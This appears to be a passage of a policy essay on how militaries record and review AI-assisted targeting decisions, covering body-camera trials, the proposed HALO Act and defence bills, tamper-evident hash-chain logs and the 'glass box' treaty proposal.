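The findings do not establish that anyone chose the expiry setting to hinder an inquiry, and people often use such settings for security. The operational details also survived the deletion in classified emails from the head of Central Command. But Hegseth was in a room with several secure ways to communicate, so having an official system available did not ensure that he used it.

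The inspector general made no recommendation about Hegseth's missing records, reasoning that the problem affected the whole department. A companion report by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) summarised seven reports from 2021 to 2024 on staff using unapproved messaging. It proposed better training for senior officials, which would help those who did not know the rule, but officials who knowingly ignored it would still face no penalty.

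### What happened when police controlled the camera

The best controlled evidence on recording comes from police body cameras. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) covers ten trials involving 2,122 officers in eight departments. The researchers randomly assigned shifts to have cameras or not. On camera shifts, officers were supposed to start recording as soon as they left the car, film nearly every encounter and tell people about the camera.

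Across all ten trials, cameras had no effect on how often officers used force. But not all the departments had followed the rules, so the researchers grouped the sites by how much choice officers had over when to record.

| Officers' control over recording | Sites | Use of force on camera shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts | 3 | 71% higher |
| Chose on all shifts | 4 | No difference |

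These results fit the idea that a camera restrains officers only when they cannot switch it off. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how much choice officers had, and departments that let officers choose may have differed in other ways. With three sites in a group, one unusual department could change the result considerably.

The measure of force is also weak because it came from officers' own reports. Officers who know that a video exists may report a struggle they would otherwise have left out, so some of the 71% could reflect more honest reporting. The researchers also counted force per arrest, a rate that rises if officers make fewer arrests but use the same amount of force. In a separate trial in Mesa, Arizona, officers with cameras did make fewer arrests.

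Other trials had conflicting results on whether cameras help at all. In a trial of more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, David Yokum and colleagues assigned cameras at random and found no clear effect on force or complaints. In Brazil, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues found that cameras calmed encounters between military police and the public. The effect varied with rank in a way that suggested junior officers were worried about their careers. The same worry might tempt an officer to switch off a camera, but none of these trials measured why officers did so.

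The police results may also overstate what recording would do in an operations centre, because they may partly reflect better behaviour by people who know that an officer is filming them. People in a targeted building cannot respond to recording in this way.

### Taking the choice away

With automatic recording, the decision to record is made before anyone knows how a strike will end, when people have less reason to resist it. This would help investigators and perhaps make approvers more careful. But Talon Anvil's drones had cameras, and the unit allegedly evaded recording by pointing them elsewhere. A system could flag every strike in which the camera turned away from the target just before impact, so that somebody outside the unit could ask why. The main drawbacks of automatic recording are that it takes up storage and reviewers' time and reduces frankness, since staff who dislike being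 recorded can talk in a corridor or use their own phones. Sceptics would expect the most important conversations to move off the record in this way.

Copies held outside the unit make deletion pointless if investigators are sure to find them. Such copies have already mattered by accident, as with *The Atlantic*'s transcript and the analyst in Qatar. The British back-ups were less secure because they stayed on special forces premises, where the military police never got access to them. An outside copy mostly serves courts and victims. It also creates another archive that could leak, so people who want to shield approvers would probably accept it only if it contained codes instead of names. Technical protection against alteration would help too, but only for entries that somebody has already made.

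### Punishing the gap

A separate offence of failing to keep a record would directly raise the penalty in the table, and would appeal to those who think people owe records to the law. But it would be hard to prove, because in the British case a prosecutor would have to distinguish sabotage from a careless data migration. If the offence required intent, convictions would be rare and the threat weak. If it did not, it could punish a crew whose equipment had failed, like the gunship crew at Kunduz, or a technician who never saw the order to preserve the data. A fairer rule might require a named senior officer to accept responsibility for preserving a file when investigators first ask for it, and to approve any later work on the system that holds it.

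An adverse inference is a presumption that a missing record would have hurt whoever failed to keep it. In the example, it might raise the chance of a finding against the officer from 10% to 30%, which would remove the advantage of having no record even without a separate penalty. Families claiming compensation from a state would gain most from the inference. A criminal court would face the same problem as in the Gotovina case, where the state held the archive rather than the defendant. A promotion board could draw the inference more safely if it considered only records that the officer personally had to keep.

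### Making candour cheaper

A military could also penalise officers less for honest mistakes that their records reveal. If such a mistake brought a penalty of 33 instead of 100, keeping the record would carry an expected penalty of about 10, the same as having none. This suits the sceptics, who want officers to write down their doubts. But victims and prosecutors could no longer use some admissions against the person who made them. The protection should therefore cover written reasons and reports of error, but not video or system logs, and it should end where there is evidence of recklessness or crime.

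Officers would also have to believe any assurances they were given. In 2023 British defence leaders circulated a letter, *Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan* (Ministry of Defence, 2023), setting out their position on vetting, discipline and criminal proceedings in connection with the inquiry. Yet most of the SAS personnel the inquiry approached refused to answer questions, according to *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (Overton, 2026). They may have thought the assurances too narrow, followed legal advice or wanted to protect colleagues. The assurances also came a decade after the killings, too late to affect what anyone wrote down at the time.

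## What military AI policies require to be recorded, and what is done

Policies on military AI may require documents about how the software works, a log of what happened in each attack, the name of a responsible person, or that person's reasons. They often require the software documents but hardly ever require reasons.

### Rules about systems

The US Defense Department adopted a typical set of ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One principle is that AI should be traceable, meaning that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. Another makes personnel responsible for how they develop and use AI. Suppose Colonel Marsh, the invented approver, had picked the rocket warehouse from a list that software ranked. The department could satisfy the traceability principle by documenting the software well, without recording why Marsh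 picked that target.

NATO's 2021 principles also call for traceability and clear human responsibility. More than 50 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It calls for methods and documentation that defence personnel can audit, but it is not legally binding. Neither text requires militaries to log each attack or record the name of whoever approved it.

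Software documentation can still help investigators after a mistaken strike. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. Investigators would want to know which version was running and whether its developers had tested it in similar weather.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires these weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. These reviews create records about the weapon, but not about any particular use of it.

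Some countries' policies assign responsibility to a designated officer. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on AI in defence, provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how their part of the organisation applies the rules. Australian policy uses the title "Accountable Officer". These officers need not be the people who approve attacks, and a force could fill every such post and still let everyone at a targeting desk share one login.

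Countries have been negotiating a draft on autonomous weapons, known as the rolling text, at the UN in Geneva. The 2025 versions centred on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Without a record of what the human knew and did, other countries would have little way to check whether a state had exercised that control.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite its policy, Directive 3000.09, by early September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

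The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want to nominate its commander by 7 January and have the command working by October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation they want. The command may therefore start work before anyone has settled what its units must record.

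### The officer the HALO Act would name

For attacks that use AI, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), a US Senate bill (Schiff, 2026), would require the Defense Secretary to identify a "designated commander" as accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI had contributed to choosing the target. The commander would also have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force."

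The bill's designated commander may not be the person who signed off on a strike, because the bill defines that commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer within the chain of command" with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. In the warehouse strike, Marsh approved the attack under authority delegated by the joint force commander, who outranks Marsh and also has authority over the weapon. Read literally, the definition would therefore pick out the joint force commander or someone more senior. A court might read it more narrowly, to mean the head of the unit operating the weapon, but the words "highest ranking" make that difficult.

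One advantage of recording a senior officer's name is that a general who set the pace of approvals, or decided to go ahead with old intelligence, would find it harder to leave a colonel with the blame.

But if the same general is accountable for every strike in a war, recording the general's name does not distinguish one strike from another. It would not help an investigator find out who saw the warning about the two people in the warehouse. It would probably not make Marsh more careful either, since Marsh would know that someone else was recorded as accountable.

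Schiff's bill does not define "class of engagements", which adds to the problem. A class might be six trucks in one convoy or every rocket store in a country. Elsewhere, the bill defines a "specific target group" as something like a particular formation of tanks, and excludes a general type of target, such as a model of tank. Using that definition for the naming rule would have stopped a commander from accepting responsibility once for a whole campaign.

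The definition also covers only officers, so the president and the defence secretary, who are civilians, could not be the designated commander. If a civilian leader had set the criteria for attacking, as Hegseth reportedly did for survivors of the boat strikes, a rule like this would still attach an officer's name to the attack.

Including administrative authority could make the wrong officer accountable. Administrative commanders train and equip forces that somebody else may use in combat. If the Autonomous Warfare Command supplied drones to Central Command, two four-star officers might have authority over the same weapon, and the one who supplied it might not know about the target.

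Schiff's bill makes the designated commander answer for the conditions under which a force attacks and also exercise judgment over targets. These jobs may need different people, because a senior officer can do the first, but whoever does the second has to look at the target. The bill also requires the commander's "independent review and analysis" before a system attacks a previously unauthorised target, and it has no provision for delegating this. During the attack on Iran, one officer doing all of this would have had about three minutes per target, so staff would probably prepare the analysis and the commander would sign it.

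A clearer rule would require two named sign-offs, one from the commander who set the limits and one from the engagement authority who approved the particular attack. Each would sign only for their own decision.

### What would go in the file

The HALO Act's record-keeping clause is better than its definition of the commander. It requires records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail to check afterwards whether the attack complied with the rules. The records might include the images the software used, how it ranked the warehouse and which pages Marsh opened.

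However, the clause has several gaps. The bill does not define "human operator", so the clause might not cover an approver who neither runs the software nor counts as the designated commander. It is also unclear whether the clause requires a record of the designated commander's actions or only their identity. "Decision logic" seems to mean the software's reasoning, and the clause does not require approvers to record their own. It also sets no minimum period for keeping the records.

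The bill mentions "secure logging" only in its list of checks before fielding, and it exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons from those checks. These weapons engage only targets a person has already selected, so a log of human decisions would be most informative for them. They would still need records, but no one would have to verify before fielding that the logging was secure.

The record-keeping rules may not cover software like Maven. They apply to weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or attack targets, whereas Maven is a platform that recommends targets for other systems to hit. The bill also exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, which might exclude the software whose mistakes an approver most needs to catch. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, by Tan (2026), calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous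 weapons" a critical gap, and any record-keeping duty that depends on the definition has the same gap.

Schiff would let personnel report concerns about AI anonymously or in confidence, which could help an analyst who thinks a target list is unsound. But this confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". This exception may mean only that people cannot use a report to hide their own crimes, which would be sensible. It could also mean that reports about serious crimes are not confidential, in which case the analyst would lose protection when reprisals were most likely.

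The bill would take effect six months after enactment. Within another six months, the defence secretary would have to review the systems in use and immediately stop using any that could not be certified. But the bill also requires regular reports on the legal justification for "continued fielding" of non-compliant systems. Officials could cite that reporting duty as a reason to keep using a system without a proper log.

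### The two defence bills

The HALO Act is one of several AI bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for the most consequential uses of AI. Just Security found that these proposals give little guidance on what records are needed to reconstruct a decision or explain it to the affected civilians.

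Parts of these bills have a better chance of becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Its Senate version mostly follows a proposal by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to Liang. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

| | HALO Act | Senate defence bill | House defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of attacks | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions | Target data and logic | A new Pentagon directive must cover auditability and traceability |
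| Who answers | The highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon | An accountable human chain of command, with details left to regulations | The new directive must cover human responsibility |
| Reports of problems | A repository of incidents and system failures | A repository that includes near misses | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |

The House bill is vaguer but wide in scope. The new directive would have to cover AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which fits Maven much better than the HALO Act's definition does. The Senate version also covers AI used in targeting. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as the ability to supervise or stop the use of force and to understand the weapon's operational context. An officer can have this ability without using it in a given case, so a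 force would need records of individual decisions to know whether anyone used it.

Collecting near misses is a good idea for the same reasons it was in aviation. But the repositories mainly collect failures of AI systems. In Minab, the main fault may have been an old database entry that software processed as designed. A strike like that might never enter the repository unless the rules also require reports of civilian harm and of people trusting the software too much.

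Neither defence bill was law by early December. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in mid-July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). A week later the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft.

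The bill may pass as part of a larger package. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining it with a stopgap spending measure that Congress needs by 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Thune thought the text might come out that weekend. The negotiators could keep, weaken or drop the record-keeping sections. If Congress passes nothing before its term ends in early January, the new Congress will have to start again.

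### How a log can reveal tampering

One of the most useful meanings of "secure logging" is keeping a log that shows whether anyone has altered it. The usual method relies on a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint.

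Three entries from the warehouse strike show how this works, using a much simpler calculation than real systems do. Each entry is written as its time followed by one digit. For the analyst's message at 01:39, the digit is the number of people reported inside, which was two, so the entry is 1392. The approval at 01:42 becomes 1421, where the last 1 means "approved", and the release of one bomb at 01:46 becomes 1461. Each fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the new entry and dividing the result by 997. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the calculation uses zero.

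| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes "two people" to "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:39, two people inside | 31 × 0 + 1392 = 1392 | 395 | 393 |
| 01:42, attack approved | 31 × 395 + 1421 = 13,666 | 705 | 643 |
| 01:46, one bomb released | 31 × 705 + 1461 = 23,316 | 385 | 457 |

Suppose that at 01:47 the system sends the last fingerprint, 385, to an inspector outside the command. The next day someone changes the analyst's message so that the warehouse seems to have been empty. When the inspector recalculates the chain, it ends in 457 instead of 385, which proves the log has changed.

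The toy calculation is easy to cheat, because adding 997 to an entry doesn't change its fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

The outside copy is essential because a person who controls the whole log can change the first entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints, so that the chain still looks intact. The inspector can detect changes only to entries that a deposited fingerprint already covers, so it also matters how often the system sends one. If it sends one a day, an officer who sees dead children on the screen at 01:50 may have hours to alter that night's entries, but almost no time if it sends one every minute.

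A fingerprint also reveals very little, so the inspector does not need access to classified files. Someone could guess a short entry such as "approved" and check whether the fingerprint matched, but adding a secret random number to each entry prevents this. Because a leak would expose only a list of meaningless numbers, people who want to shield approvers' names should find fingerprints easier to accept than a full copy outside the command.

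Nobody can rebuild a lost file from its fingerprint, so if the military destroys the log, the inspector can prove only that it once existed. Even such limited proof would have helped in the Gotovina case, where the judges doubted that some of the artillery papers had ever existed.

### The glass box

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed using such fingerprints to enforce a treaty against autonomous weapons. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, their working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, addresses the problem that inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a person or a computer is controlling a drone. The difference may lie entirely in the software, which a state could replace after the inspectors leave.

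The proposal was for states to keep evidence of human control for each attack in a "glass box", named by analogy with an aircraft's black box. The state would keep the secret records of what the operator saw and did, and the treaty organisation would hold only digital fingerprints of those records. If another country alleged that a drone had attacked autonomously, the state could open the record for that attack. Inspectors would check it against the fingerprint and look for the operator's command to fire.

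A state that had followed the treaty could therefore clear itself without publishing all its operations. Inspectors could also ask why there was no fingerprint for an attack that satellites or witnesses had recorded. But the number of fingerprints might reveal how many attacks a force had made, so states would probably want to add dummy entries.

The glass box would provide better evidence that a human gave the order than that the human made a real decision. If an officer presses a button every 20 seconds as software presents targets, each press is genuine evidence of a human command. A treaty meant to distinguish the two would need standards for how much time and information the operator must have, and inspectors would have to check the records for both.

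### What a sealed log cannot prove

Cryptography can show that a log has not changed since a certain time, but not that it was true when written. If an officer falsely records that a building is a barracks, a sealed log will preserve the false entry. In Uruzgan, a sealed copy of the headquarters log would have preserved its inflated count of armed people.

The chain also cannot show what staff never logged. A gap in the entry numbers can reveal a deletion, but a phone call that nobody recorded leaves no gap.

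Personal logins have a similar weakness. A *digital signature*, made with a user's secret key, can show that somebody used Marsh's key to approve the attack, but not that Marsh was at the desk, because a tired officer may have let a colleague use the login. A fingerprint reader would make logins harder to borrow, though a colleague could still do all the checking and then call Marsh over to touch the reader.

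None of this can show that the approver was paying attention. Eye-tracking cameras would help a little, but people can look straight at a warning without taking it in.

A deposited fingerprint can establish that a reason was on file before the bomb fell. Officers who write their reasons after learning who died will naturally emphasise whatever makes the attack look sensible. Reviewers could trust an earlier reason more, even if it is only "Valid military objective", because the approver could not have adjusted it to fit the result.

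### What fielded systems record

Militaries have published very little about what their targeting systems log. Just Security cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson showing that American forces have used Maven in targeting since at least 2019, when they used it in the operation that killed the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. There are still no public rules on what an approver using it must record.

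Some of what Maven records can be inferred. The Pentagon's AI chief gave a court a figure for the targets in Iran that Maven had helped forces hit, so someone could apparently link those targets to the platform. Unless the figure was a rough total from elsewhere, this is an improvement on 2024, when Central Command could not say whether AI had any part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The reported warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike also suggest that the system could record which alerts appeared and who dismissed them, but nobody outside the military knows whether it did.

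Even the senators who want better logs seem unsure what logging already exists. Schiff's bill would require annual reports on gaps in the infrastructure needed for "traceability, auditability, risk analysis, and forensics". Congress would benefit from such a report before writing detailed rules, because a duty to keep certain data achieves little if the system never collected it.

The Pentagon could publish a list stating, for each targeting system, whether it logs the software version, the age of the data, each alert, and the approver's identity and reasons, and how long it keeps those records. This could tell outsiders a great deal without revealing secrets about any target.

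### Who reads the logs

The Pentagon has been cutting the staff who might review the records, including Central Command's civilian-harm team. The Senate bill would give more work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. But according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli forces in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day. If a careful review of one target's file took two hours, reviewing all of them would take 34,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 17 people. A file with hours of drone video would take far longer.

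A random sample is much more manageable. One person could review 5% of the files, 850 in all, in about ten months. If 2% of the attacks had unexpectedly killed civilians, the sample would include about 17 of these attacks and miss the other 323 or so. It could still show whether approvers were routinely dismissing alerts or copying out the same reason, but the reviewers would need to examine every credible allegation of civilian deaths separately.

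Software could read every file and flag the most unusual ones, such as an approval given seconds after a warning. Reviewers might then trust the software too much and ignore the files it didn't flag. Adding some randomly chosen files to their queue would show how much the software was missing.

The HALO Act requires records detailed enough to review an attack afterward, and regular reports to Congress on significant uses of AI and critical incidents. But it doesn't assign anyone to review ordinary attacks. An approver could reasonably conclude that nobody will read the records unless an attack goes badly wrong and someone outside the military finds out.
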